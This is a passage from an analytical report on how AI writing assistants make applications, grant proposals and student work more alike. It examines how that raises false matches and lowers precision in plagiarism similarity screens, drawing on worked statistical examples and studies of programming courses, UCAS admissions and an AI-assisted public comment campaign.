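where r is the similarity of whatever in the two letters does not come from the post. If those parts are unrelated, r is 0, and raising c from 0.11 to 0.29 lifts the similarity between the letters only from about 0.01 to 0.08. If the tool also gives everyone the same greeting, claims and closing, r might be 0.5, and the letters would have a similarity of about 0.54. Nearly everything depends on r, and comparing letters with job posts does not reveal it.

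Better tailoring made the letters less useful to employers. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the freelancer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so freelancers who tailored their letters by hand lost some of the benefit too. The correlation between a freelancer's reputation score on the platform and being contacted rose by 22%, which favors established workers over newcomers.

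Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found much the same on the same platform, using a language model to judge how well each application fitted the job. Before language models spread, an application that fitted one standard deviation better than average helped a programmer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers placed much less value on fit, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job. Both studies compared applications with job posts rather than with each other, so neither measure can show whether a similarity screen would find more matches among honest applicants.

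### Grant proposals

Researchers now widely use AI when writing grant proposals. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 words and phrases typical of AI writing in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects, from late 2017 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these terms rose by 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 27% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 54% at UK Research and Innovation. The length of abstracts and sentences hardly changed.

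In 2026 the rate was well below its peak at the NSF and the British agency but still rising at the NIH. As with "delve" in conference papers, a fall does not necessarily mean that researchers are using AI less. These counts are a somewhat inconsistent measure of AI adoption, and they do not show whether proposals have become more alike.

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026, forthcoming in *PNAS*) tests for convergence more directly. The researchers collected about 131,000 abstracts of NSF and NIH awards from 2021 to 2025. Two large US universities also gave them about 5,700 confidential proposals, including some that the agencies had rejected. To estimate AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and noted which words became more or less common. They then estimated what fraction of each later abstract's sentences showed the same pattern. From 2023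 on, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another centered on 10 to 15% of sentences.

To measure how distinctive each project was, they embedded its abstract with SPECTER2, a model built for scientific text, and averaged its distance from the abstracts of all the projects the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the projects within each year from 0, the most typical, to 100, the most distinctive. They compared each researcher's abstracts with others by the same person to avoid comparing cautious researchers with adventurous ones.

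Abstracts with more signs of AI use were less distinctive, in both the awards and the confidential proposals. Among NSF awards, abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th. Among NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points. The NSF difference is a modest but noticeable shift toward what the agency already funds.

A model that rewrites an abstract in standard scientific prose might make a project look typical without changing it. To check, Qian and colleagues took 6,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts from 2021 for each agency. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand those into a new abstract, which changed the wording but kept the science. On average, the rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as far from the previous year's awards as the originals. If rewording alone barely changes that distance,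 the lower distinctiveness of AI-assisted proposals probably reflects the research they propose.

The control does not show that AI changed the researchers' ideas. A scientist planning an ambitious project and a routine one might save time by having a chatbot draft the routine proposal. AI use would then correlate with conventional content without causing it. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and describe their results as correlations. The result also depends somewhat on how they detect AI use. When they used Gemini instead of GPT-3.5 as the example of AI writing, the link between AI use and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that GPT-3.5 better matches what researchers were using in 2023.

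The ranking also does not show that proposals as a whole have grown more uniform, because it runs from 0 to 100 every year, however tightly the projects cluster. The researchers got similar results with the raw distances, but those results also compare abstracts that show more AI use with abstracts that show less. They do not track the variety of the whole pool over time. And a project can move toward the middle of its agency's portfolio without coming especially close to any one other proposal, which is the kind of match that searches for copied proposals are meant to find.

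Convergence may even have helped applicants at the NIH, where the same increase in AI use was associated with a 4-point higher chance of funding. Funded projects with more AI use also produced about 5% more papers, though not significantly more highly cited ones. The researchers found no such links at the NSF. If reviewers at some agencies reward proposals that resemble past successes, applicants have a reason to write similar proposals whether or not they use AI.

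### Funders' rules on AI-written proposals

The two US agencies have responded with different rules, which Qian and colleagues summarize. The NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. The NSF holds researchers responsible for the accuracy and originality of their proposals and encourages them to disclose their use of generative AI.

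Both policies concern how a proposal was produced, which a similarity screen cannot establish. It is risky to read a match between two AI-assisted proposals as plagiarism, because the applicants may have broken the NIH's rule on AI without either copying the other.

It is too early to judge whether the NIH's rule has reduced AI use. Naser found that words typical of AI were still becoming more common in NIH award abstracts in 2026, but some of those awards probably went to applications submitted before the NIH announced the rule.

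### Press releases and other official writing

The evidence on official documents is mostly about AI adoption. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a Stanford dissertation, Liang (2026) reports growing AI use in United Nations and corporate press releases, job postings and consumer complaints. The method estimates what share of a large collection a model wrote or modified, much as Qian and colleagues did for grants. It does not compare one press release with another.

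Convergence would also be harder to measure in official writing than in personal statements. Press offices reuse templates, job titles and standard descriptions of their organizations, so their documents were already alike before ChatGPT. A fair test would have to remove this boilerplate first, as MOSS discards the code that an instructor handed out.

Liang's chapter on scientific papers offers a model for such a test. It measures how far papers are from the other papers most similar to them, which is much closer to what a similarity screen does than an average over a whole collection. AI use made little difference when papers were compared with those from 2022 and more when they were compared with those from 2023, and Liang suggests that language models may be making recent papers more similar. None of the studies described here covers visa statements or audit reports. The same comparison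 for those documents would be more useful to the institutions that screen them than another estimate of how many people use AI.

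## How does convergence change the error rates of a similarity screen?

Convergence makes a similarity screen wrongly flag more honest strangers. The screen also misses more copiers, because an assistant has reworded what they copied. False matches can rise steeply because the screen compares every text with every other, so even a tiny chance of coincidence adds up over millions of comparisons. No one has measured these error rates for applications, so the rates in the worked example below are illustrative, and the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

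### Counting pairs

A set of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten texts make 45 pairs, and 10,000 texts make 49,995,000. The expected number of false matches is the number of innocent pairs multiplied by the false-match rate, which is the chance that the screen flags two independently written texts. Doubling the number of texts therefore roughly quadruples the false matches.

Forensic scientists have met the same problem with DNA. In 2001, analysts in Arizona reported that two people in a database of 65,493 had matching DNA at nine of 13 tested locations. The estimated frequency of the shared profile was 1 in 754 million, but *The rarity of DNA profiles* (Weir, 2007) points out that the database contained more than two billion pairs of people, so the chance of at least one such match was about 94%.

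Checking one new text against a library takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of texts, but the risk of a false match still grows with the library. Laurent, Burgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, simulated searches for one crime-scene profile in DNA databases of different sizes. A rule that required six matching locations had a 1.15% chance of producing a false match among 100,000 people and a 99.7% chance among 50 million. UCAS adds each new statement to its library, so the risk of a false match at a fixed threshold also grows over time there if nothing else changes.

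Now suppose that a share q of the writers use the same assistant. The chance that both members of a random pair use it is about q². If half the writers do, that is a quarter of all pairs. Those pairs have their own, higher false-match rate, f₁, while the others keep the old rate, f₀. The expected number of false matches is then approximately

$$F \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\left[q^2 f_1 + (1-q^2)\,f_0\right]$$

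This treats a pair with one assisted writer like a pair with none, which may overstate how often mixed pairs match. In an experiment cited by Dickey, MOSS scored ChatGPT's programs as less similar to students' programs than those programs were to one another.

The chance of a coincidental DNA match also rises when people are related. Weir calculates that two unrelated people have about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of matching at all 13 locations. For first cousins the chance is about 100 times higher, and for full siblings it is 5 in a million. Two applicants who use the same assistant are a little like relatives, because their texts come partly from the same source even though neither copied the other.

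### A worked example

A hypothetical program has 10,000 applicants, including 50 pairs with copied statements. In the "after" scenario, half the applicants use the same assistant.

| | Before assistants | After half the writers adopt one |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 49,995,000 | 49,995,000 |
| Copied pairs | 50 | 50 |
| Share of copied pairs caught | 80% | 50% |
| False-match rate, both writers assisted | – | 1 in 100,000 |
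| False-match rate, all other pairs | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| True matches | 40 | 25 |
| False matches | 5 | about 129 |
| Precision | 89% | 16% |

Before the change, 40 of the 45 matches are real. Afterwards, the roughly 12.5 million pairs in which both writers used the assistant produce about 125 false matches, and the other 37.5 million produce about four. Only 25 of the 154 matches are now real. About 250 honest applicants appear in at least one match, up from about ten.

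Precision falls mostly because false matches increase. Even if the screen still caught 80% of the copies, precision would be 24%. If false matches had stayed at five, precision would be 83% even with 50% of the copies caught.

The screen's false positive rate would still look excellent, at fewer than three innocent pairs in a million, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a similar example for AI-text detectors. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays has a precision of 95% when half the essays are AI-written, but only 16% when 1% are. Precision falls in that example because the base rate falls, whereas in the admissions example the number of copied pairs stays the same and convergence alone lowers precision.

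The number of assisted pairs grows with the square of q, so early results can be misleading. With the same rates, the screen would produce about ten false matches if 10% of applicants used the assistant, 25 if 20% did, and 322 if 80% did. An institution that checked its screen in the first year might see only a few extra matches and conclude that it still worked.

The result depends heavily on f₁, the rate at which assisted pairs match falsely. If that rate were 1 in a million, ten times the old rate instead of 100 times, there would be about 16 false matches and precision would be 61%. At three times the old rate, precision would be 77%. Evidence that exact wording has converged is weak; for example, the share of repeated phrases in CHI papers is nearly flat. A small increase in the false match rate is therefore plausible for screens that count long shared passages. A larger increase is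 more plausible for screens that compare meaning.

The number of false matches also depends on whether applicants use the same assistant. Suppose the 5,000 assisted applicants divide equally among four assistants, and only people who use the same one are more likely to match. There are then about 3.1 million high-risk pairs instead of 12.5 million, and about 36 false matches in total. This reduction occurs only if the screen scores text from different assistants as less similar than text from the same one.

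### The same match against different reference populations

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a given resemblance is under a common source than under independent writing. It turns the odds of copying before the match into the odds after it:

$$\text{odds after the match} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the match}$$

There are 50 copied pairs and almost 50 million innocent ones, so the odds that a random pair involves copying are about one to a million. Before assistants, the screen flags 80% of copied pairs and 1 in 10 million innocent pairs. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.0000001, or 8 million. Multiplying this by the initial odds gives odds of eight to one that a flagged pair involves copying, which is the same 89% as before.

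After assistants spread, the screen's error rates depend on the reference population, the set of independently written texts an investigator uses to judge how unusual a resemblance is. The table assumes that copying is equally common in every kind of pair and that the screen catches half of it.

| Reference population | Chance that independent texts match | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a match is a copy |
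|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at most one assisted writer | 1 in 10 million | 5,000,000 | 83% |
| All pairs of current applicants | 1 in 388,000 | 194,000 | 16% |
| Pairs with two assisted writers | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

The same two essays, with the same similarity score, could fall in any of the three rows. An institution that calibrated its screen on essays written before ChatGPT would in effect apply the first row to everyone. For two assisted writers, it would overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 100.

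Which population to use depends on what the investigator knows. If both applicants used the assistant, the third row applies. If nothing is known about how they wrote, the second does. The match itself is also evidence of how they wrote, because in the example pairs of assisted writers make up only a quarter of all pairs but 97% of false matches. *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2014) reaches the same conclusion about voice recordings. It shows that when investigators do not know whether a suspect is a native speaker, the recording itself should help to settle the question.

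Brümmer and de Villiers also warn against calculating the two halves of a likelihood ratio from different background assumptions. With AI-assisted essays, an investigator could easily attribute the differences between two essays to an assistant rewording a copy, but then estimate how rarely honest essays match from people who wrote alone. That estimate has to allow for honest writers using an assistant too.

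People can reasonably disagree about the choice. *Forensic identification* (2012) considers a trait that is rare in the suspect's own subpopulation but common in some others. The prosecution will prefer to use the frequency in the suspect's group, while the defence will point to the other groups the culprit could have come from. The paper concludes that a court could justify either approach. The same dispute could arise over an essay if the applicant may have used an assistant but belongs to a group that rarely uses them.

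A debate about language models shows how much the reference population can matter. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that rewording a request lowered the average similarity by only 0.04. It mainly compared these answers with pairs of answers to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measured a median embedding similarity of about 0.11 for such pairs, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It found similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" that compare time to a river and to a thief.

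A similarity of 0.75 is therefore quite common between different answers to the same request, though it would be very unusual between answers to different requests. Applicants to the same program usually answer the same question, so comparing them with the same-request figure is much fairer. The re-evaluation also found that similarity, even with a threshold of 0.8, only modestly predicted whether two answers shared an idea.

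### Missed copies and flagged strangers

Screens that count exact wording and screens that compare meaning tend to fail in opposite ways. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news, a text-similarity detector caught 92% of word-for-word copies but none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. The rewriting test covered only 20 groups of copies and one model, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but any screen that counts shared runs of words has the same weakness.

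Comparing embeddings can find these copies, but it also flags more people who never copied. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared answers from different language models, which were more alike in meaning than in wording. On its scale, a score near 1 means that two models' answers are almost as close to each other as answers from a single model. The score was 0.905 for embeddings but only 0.341 and 0.505 for two standard measures of shared wording.

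This affects the earlier calculation with four assistants. Dividing applicants among several assistants should reduce false matches in a screen that counts shared phrases. It would reduce them much less in a screen based on embeddings, where users of different assistants may match almost as often as users of the same one.

Programming assignments show a similar problem. *Same Same But Different* (2025) found that programs written by GPT-4 resembled one another more than unrelated human programs did, under every method it tested. The difference was larger with methods designed to detect disguised copying. One of these, Nocte, converts programs to a standard form before comparing them, so that restructuring copied code doesn't hide the copying. It separated restructured copies from independent work almost perfectly, but it also made independent human programs look slightly more alike, because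 standardizing removes some honest differences too.

*Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise found that defenses designed to catch disguised copying also picked up similarities among AI-generated programs. An instructor who bans AI may welcome these matches, but an admissions office that allows applicants to polish their own work with AI would have to count them as false positives.

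Adjusting the threshold cannot fix both problems. Copied pairs and independent pairs each have a range of similarity scores, and where the ranges overlap, a score does not reveal which kind of pair produced it. Schnell gives the standard formula for the lowest possible error when a detector must choose between two sources that are equally common. Applied to similarity scores, it is

$$\text{lowest error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \min\{P_{\text{copied}}(s),\,P_{\text{independent}}(s)\}$$

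Here the two probabilities are how often copied pairs and independent pairs produce the score s. The best rule picks the more likely explanation for each score, so it is wrong whenever the less likely one is true. Convergence increases the overlap between the two groups' scores, because assistants raise the scores of independent pairs and rewriting lowers the scores of copied ones. A better measure of resemblance could reduce this overlap, but changing the threshold cannot.

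Suppose the program in the worked example chooses a stricter threshold that cuts every false-match rate to a tenth of its earlier value but catches only 30% of the copied pairs. It would then flag about 13 false matches and 15 true ones. Precision would rise from 16% to 54%, but missed copies would rise from 25 to 35. These rates are again illustrative, and the real trade-off between false matches and missed copies could be better or worse.

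A strict limit on false matches can exclude most true matches when there is little information to compare. In DNA simulations, Laurent and colleagues set a threshold that would allow about one false match in a billion comparisons. It kept 81 to 93% of the true matches when seven DNA locations were available, 40 to 58% with six, and only 2 to 4% with four. Rewriting a copied essay has a similar effect to losing some of these locations, because it removes distinctive details that could have identified the source.

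### Why cluster-based screens can fail suddenly

An institution looking for a paid writer or a shared template may be more interested in groups of texts than in pairs. A simple cluster-based screen links each pair of matching texts and treats each connected group as a possible fraud operation. If Ana's essay matches Ben's and Ben's matches Carla's, all three go into one cluster, even if Ana's and Carla's do not match. This can reveal a writer with many customers, but one false match can also join two unrelated groups.

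A random-graph model shows when these links can spread widely. Suppose there are 5,000 assisted writers, none of whom copied, and every pair has the same independent chance of a false match. Let c be the average number of false matches per writer, which is the false-match rate multiplied by 4,999. If we follow the links from one writer, each writer we reach leads to about c new ones. The chain usually dies out if c is below 1, but if c is above 1, it can keep growing until it includes a large part of the population.

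*A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) gives the equation for S, the share of the population in this large cluster:

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. Above 1, a second solution appears and rises quickly as c increases. For 5,000 writers, c reaches 1 at a false-match rate of about 1 in 5,000.

| False-match rate | Average false matches per writer | Largest cluster |
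|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | mostly isolated pairs |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | small groups |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1.25 | about 1,860 writers |
| 1 in 2,500 | 2 | about 3,980 writers |

A modest update to an assistant could raise the false-match rate from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 4,000. A screen that had produced many small clusters would then put more than a third of the assisted writers into a single cluster. The rate in the worked example, 1 in 100,000, is well below the danger point, but the danger point also depends on the number of writers. In a national system with 200,000 applicants, half of them assisted, that same rate would reach the danger point, because each assisted writer would have an average of one false match.

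By the time a large cluster forms, a pair-based screen would already be reporting obviously too many false matches. If 1 in 5,000 pairs matched falsely, the 5,000 writers would produce about 2,500 false pairs. Cluster-based screens can reach this rate more easily because their designers may accept weaker matches between individuals, reasoning that a group of matches is stronger evidence.

Real texts do not match independently. Essays on the same topic tend to form local groups, which may delay the growth of one large cluster. A very generic essay can speed up that growth by matching several otherwise unrelated groups. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in software that combines duplicate business records. A record with only the name "Sakura Sushi" matches one restaurant in Portland and another in Seattle, because nothing in it conflicts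 with either. The software then joins all the records as if they described one restaurant.

Pavani and colleagues compared ways of clustering records in six collections. Their starting method assigned each record to a central one without following chains of links. In a collection of 5 million records, following chains instead cut the F1 score from 0.667 to 0.002. But it raised the score for a set of academic references from 0.321 to 0.885. They conclude that chaining is safe if precision is above 0.9 before chaining and creates huge clusters if it is below 0.5.

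Their own results do not fully support the upper limit. On a collection of place names, chaining lowered the F1 score from 0.889 to 0.771 even though precision started at 0.994. The lower limit is more worrying for the admissions example, where precision has already fallen to 16%.

The shape of a cluster can help show how it arose. In the random-graph model, members of the 1,860-writer cluster match only about two others each. By contrast, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) reports 68 accounts that all shared identical sequences of hashtags, so each account matched the other 67. The accounts also had similar usernames and posted within minutes of one another. When the researchers linked users by similar wording in video transcripts or comments, they found no convincing sign of coordination, and they suggest that ordinary users often reuse and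 remix each other's material. Density alone would not prove coordination among applicants, because many of them could innocently produce a dense cluster of essays by giving an assistant the same request.

### Who gets falsely matched

False matches mainly affect people who use assistants, even if they copy no more often than anyone else. In the worked example, an assisted applicant has about a 5% chance of at least one false match, compared with about 0.1% for an unassisted applicant. Groups with more assistant users therefore have more members at the higher risk.

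In the public policy program studied by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants in 2025. If those were the shares who actually used the same assistant, and the illustrative false-match rates applied, international applicants would be about 1.8 times as likely to be falsely matched. The gap would be wider if the screen compared applicants only within each group, because both writers would be assisted in 48% of international pairs and 15% of domestic pairs, a more than threefold difference.

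This may understate the difference, because it assumes that assisted texts are equally alike in every group. Essays that an assistant translated or rewrote in full are probably more alike than essays in which it fixed a few commas. Moon and colleagues found larger shifts among minority applicants, which is consistent with a higher false-match rate for them but does not establish one.

A match is also weaker evidence of copying when both writers are assisted. By the earlier calculation, 5% of matches between two assisted writers are copies, compared with 83% of matches between other pairs. If staff treat every match as equally suspicious, they will be far too suspicious of assisted writers and too lenient toward the rest.

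### Replacing the invented rates

An institution could estimate the false-match rate for unassisted writers from its old files. Isley and colleagues did something similar for AI-text detectors, and found that looser settings raised GPTZero's error rate per essay about tenfold. A similarity screen would take more work, because two matching essays from 2020 may involve copying, whereas an AI detector's flag on an essay from that year is almost certainly wrong. Someone would have to investigate each match before counting it as false.

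Researchers cannot use old essays to measure how often assisted writers match. They would need essays from people who are known to have worked independently and who used assistants as they normally would. Having one model rewrite every essay with the same instruction would probably overstate the match rate. The writers should also answer the same question as real applicants, since the subject affects how similar their essays are.

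The sample has to be large because the rates are small. A thousand writers would provide 499,500 pairs. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would expect only about five false matches. If they found none, a rule of thumb (three divided by the number of pairs) would put the upper limit on the rate at about 1 in 167,000, which is 60 times the illustrative rate for unassisted writers. The uncertainty would be greater than this suggests because each essay appears in 999 pairs, so the comparisons are not independent.

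Testing a few hundred pairs would be almost useless for this purpose. The simulation in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* assumes a 5% chance of wrongly treating independent reports as copies, and some of its data point to 1%. Over 50 million pairs, even a 1% error rate would produce half a million false matches, though it might seem acceptable for a single comparison.

Researchers need a separate test to measure the share of copies that a screen catches. They could add known copies to the collection, some word for word and some rewritten with current AI assistants. To learn how many real applicants copy, an institution would also have to investigate a random sample of texts that did not match, since the flagged cases don't include the copies the screen missed.

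Finally, the results need to cover the different groups of people who will be screened. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, calls for researchers to report the errors and bias of forensic methods across diverse populations. An average false-match rate could hide a much higher one among applicants who share a first language and a translation tool. The measurements would also go out of date as people change assistants and developers release new models, so an institution would have to repeat them, probably for each admissions cycle.

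## Can similarity screens still catch copied and mass-produced text?

Similarity screens still catch people who copy from one another with few changes. They catch much less when each person gets a separate text from a language model, and they cannot show whether the person named on a text agreed to send it. The best field evidence comes from programming courses, where instructors have used software to compare students' work since the 1990s. The evidence from university admissions is mostly counts of flagged statements, which are hard to interpret.

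### Cheating that leaves no match

*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a C programming course at Purdue University in spring 2026, MOSS found only two or three pairs of students per assignment suspected of copying from one another, a clear drop from earlier years. Over 13 assignments, that makes at most about 39 pairs, or 78 students. In the same semester, staff decided they had enough evidence to pursue 267 of 584 students for using a language model.

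Staff identified these students with Argus, a program that examines how each student's code developed. The course server saves a copy of the code each time a student tests it. Argus checks these copies for language features the course has not taught, and for times when at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more a minute, as happens when someone pastes code. Three staff members separately reviewed the students with the highest Argus scores, then met to agree on each case.

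The 267 cases are staff judgments, and some may be wrong, but two other results support them. The average Argus score rose from 0.5 in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, to 11.9 in 2026. Flagged students averaged 61.9% on supervised written exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. Even if half the cases were wrong, the remaining students would outnumber all those in MOSS's matches. Two chatbot answers to the same assignment may share too little code for MOSS to match them.

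In *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual method by looking for code that was unusually different from the rest of the class's. They studied 983 students in an introductory Python course over two semesters, one of them before ChatGPT was in wide use. Some students had taken only 17 seconds to read a question and submit a seven-line program. The researchers picked out the programs least like the others and checked them for telltale features, such as syntax the course had not covered or comments longer than the code. Answers with these features became modestly more common in the second semester, and their main source seemed to shift from homework sites such as Chegg to ChatGPT.

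These features were about ten times as common in homework as in supervised exams. From this, Chen and colleagues infer that about 10% of the flagged homework answers were the students' own work. They call this figure a false positive rate, but it is one minus the precision, which would be about 90%. A student who already knew more Python than the course taught could easily be among the 10% wrongly flagged.

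### What happened to similarity in one course

*The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) compared two classes at a Dutch university that completed the same three Python assignments. The first class took the course in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and the second in 2024. The researchers used JPlag, a tool similar to MOSS, to find each student's closest match among classmates. A score of 1 means JPlag found no difference between two programs. They also compared the 2024 programs with answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

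| | Assignment 1 (simplest) | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 (most open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an identical match, 2022 | 48% | 61% | 0% |
| Students with an identical match, 2024 | 52% | 1% | 1% |
| Median closest match, 2022 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Median closest match, 2024 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Median similarity to AI answers, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

On the second assignment, students seem to have stopped copying from each other, perhaps because a chatbot was easier. Their programs did not resemble the chatbots' answers either, but that low score does not rule out AI use. The researchers compared the programs with a small fixed set of answers generated in March 2025, and a model can solve the same problem in many ways. Alternatively, one solution may have circulated among the 2022 students but not among their successors. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues had no record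 of who used AI and make no claim about the cause.

On the third assignment, programs became more alike without becoming identical, a change that makes an old threshold unreliable. Flagging every JPlag score above 0.6 would have caught at most a quarter of the 2022 class but more than half of the 2024 class.

### Honest matches on short assignments

About half the students had an identical match on the simplest assignment in both years, which suggests that the task left little room for variety. Hicks, Shi and colleagues, in *An Approach to Detect Abnormal Submissions for CodeWorkout Dataset*, found the same problem in short exercises completed before 2021. MOSS reported high similarity for most students' submissions and could not separate students the researchers suspected of cheating from those who seemed to have done the work themselves.

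Hicks and colleagues write that two students like those in their example could have 93% of their solutions match without any sign of cheating. Dickey cites this study as showing that MOSS flagged 93% of submissions on some exercises, but the figure is not a false positive rate for a whole class. Hicks and colleagues' conclusion that no reasonable threshold exists for these exercises still holds.

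Pang, Vahid and Denzler (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection*, describe an introductory course in which small programs from the early weeks produced many highly similar pairs, often when copying was unlikely. The instructors added other measures of suspicious work. Of 30 cheating cases among 300 students over three terms, most rested on evidence other than similarity. Pang and colleagues report that all the students in these cases admitted cheating and none later contested the finding. These admissions are better confirmation than a reviewer's opinion, but they provide no information about students who cheated and were not caught.

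### Copying that screens still find

A screen can also catch some AI-written code if the instructor has similar code to compare it with. In a competitive programming course at Purdue, Dickey adds published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub and several AI-written answers to the pool that MOSS searches. A student's program may then match one of these even if no classmate wrote anything like it. This works only when the student's chatbot gives an answer close to one the instructor has collected.

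Dickey reviewed every case by hand in spring 2025. About 80% of the matches were obviously the same code, another 19% were clearly rewritten versions of it, and 1% were false positives. These are one instructor's judgments, and Dickey rarely interviewed the students. The low error rate also depends on which matches count as flags. Dickey describes another class of about 250 students in which MOSS listed around 1,000 pairs. Staff narrowed these to about 100 suspicious cases and confirmed 20 to 40. If each case was one pair, 2 to 4% of the listed pairs were confirmed.

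Staff noticed some cheating that the software missed. In spring 2025, 15 students solved an early assignment with an unusual search technique that the course taught two topics later. Teaching assistants became suspicious when students brought this code to office hours, and the staff then found the rest by reading every accepted submission.

Rewriting a copied program with a language model does not always hide the copying. Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) tested a method that compares programs by short sequences of their instructions in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*. The method still recognized Java programs that language models had rewritten, although some models' versions were harder to recognize than others. The test used known copies, so it shows that detection is possible but not how often instructors would catch copied work.

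### Why UCAS's flag counts are hard to interpret

In 2023 UCAS flagged 7,300 personal statements for plagiarism, up from 3,559 two years earlier, according to Erudera's *Plagiarism Cases Double in UK University Applications Over Two Years* (2024). More applicants may have copied, but honest statements may also have become more alike, or UCAS's software may have become better at finding matches. The growing library of earlier statements can also produce more matches.

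The timing suggests that ChatGPT was not the main cause of the rise. EdCentral puts the increase in the year after ChatGPT's launch at 15%. If that figure compares 2023 with 2022, UCAS had already flagged about 6,350 statements in 2022, and three quarters of the two-year increase came before chatbots could have had much effect. Wayne Holmes, a professor of AI and education at University College London, also thought ChatGPT was unlikely to have caused the rise.

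Counts of flagged applicants had jumped before. The Independent's *Rise in 'copied' university statements* reports 3,098 for 2008, 2,450 for 2010 and 8,458 for 2011, the last of which is higher than the 2023 count. Copying probably didn't more than triple in a single year, so a change in UCAS's checks seems a more likely explanation.

The definition of a flag can matter even more. Times Higher Education's *Attack of the clones* (2011) reported nearly 30,000 flagged statements for the previous year, about 12 times the Independent's figure for 2010. Its figure covers every statement in which the software found at least 10% identical text. The Independent's figure may include only the statements that UCAS staff reported to universities after reading them.

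In the 2023 figures, international students made up one in five applicants but three in five flagged cases, so an international applicant was about six times as likely to be flagged as a British one. Some of this gap may reflect copying, and some may come from applicants who share an agent, a template or a translation tool, but the counts do not separate these causes.

Newer figures in UCAS's *Verification Service Report 2025* count applications from UK residents that UCAS flagged for further consideration. The number fell from 630 in 2023 to 500 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. But if British applicants received two fifths of the 7,300 similarity flags in 2023, they received about 2,900, far more than the 630 in the verification count. Most similarity flags are evidently not included in that count, so its decline is not evidence that statements have become less alike or that fewer applicants copy.

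UCAS could learn more by running the same software, with the same threshold and a library of the same size, on statements from before and after ChatGPT, and investigating a sample of the matches. The content of the matches matters as well as their number. The 2007 check that found 234 stories about burnt pyjamas also found 370 statements that opened with "A fascination for how the human body works", Times Higher Education reported. Today a chatbot might suggest that opening to many honest applicants to medicine, but it is much less likely to invent the same pyjama accident for 234 people.

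Universities' decisions to drop Turnitin are also weak evidence about how well screening works. Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, blames the universities' budget crisis (Times Higher Education, *Turnitin chief*, 2026). He admits that the company communicated badly about changes to its use of student data, but believes some universities are using this as an excuse. He has an obvious interest in blaming budgets, but a university short of money might well cancel a service that still works.

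### The South Coast air quality comments

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles region, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric appliances and charged manufacturers a fee for each new gas one, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

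Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract no more than a handful. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. CiviClick advertises tools for writing custom letters instead of the repetitive form letters such campaigns often use. It is unclear how this campaign used AI.

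The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion.

If the five people who replied were a random sample, their three denials would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the comments being unauthorized. Even 15% would be about 3,000 comments. But the five weren't a random sample, because people chose whether to answer the email. Someone who has just learned of a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending it. Emailing a random sample and getting 200 replies would have narrowed the estimate to within about seven percentage points, but the same bias could remain.

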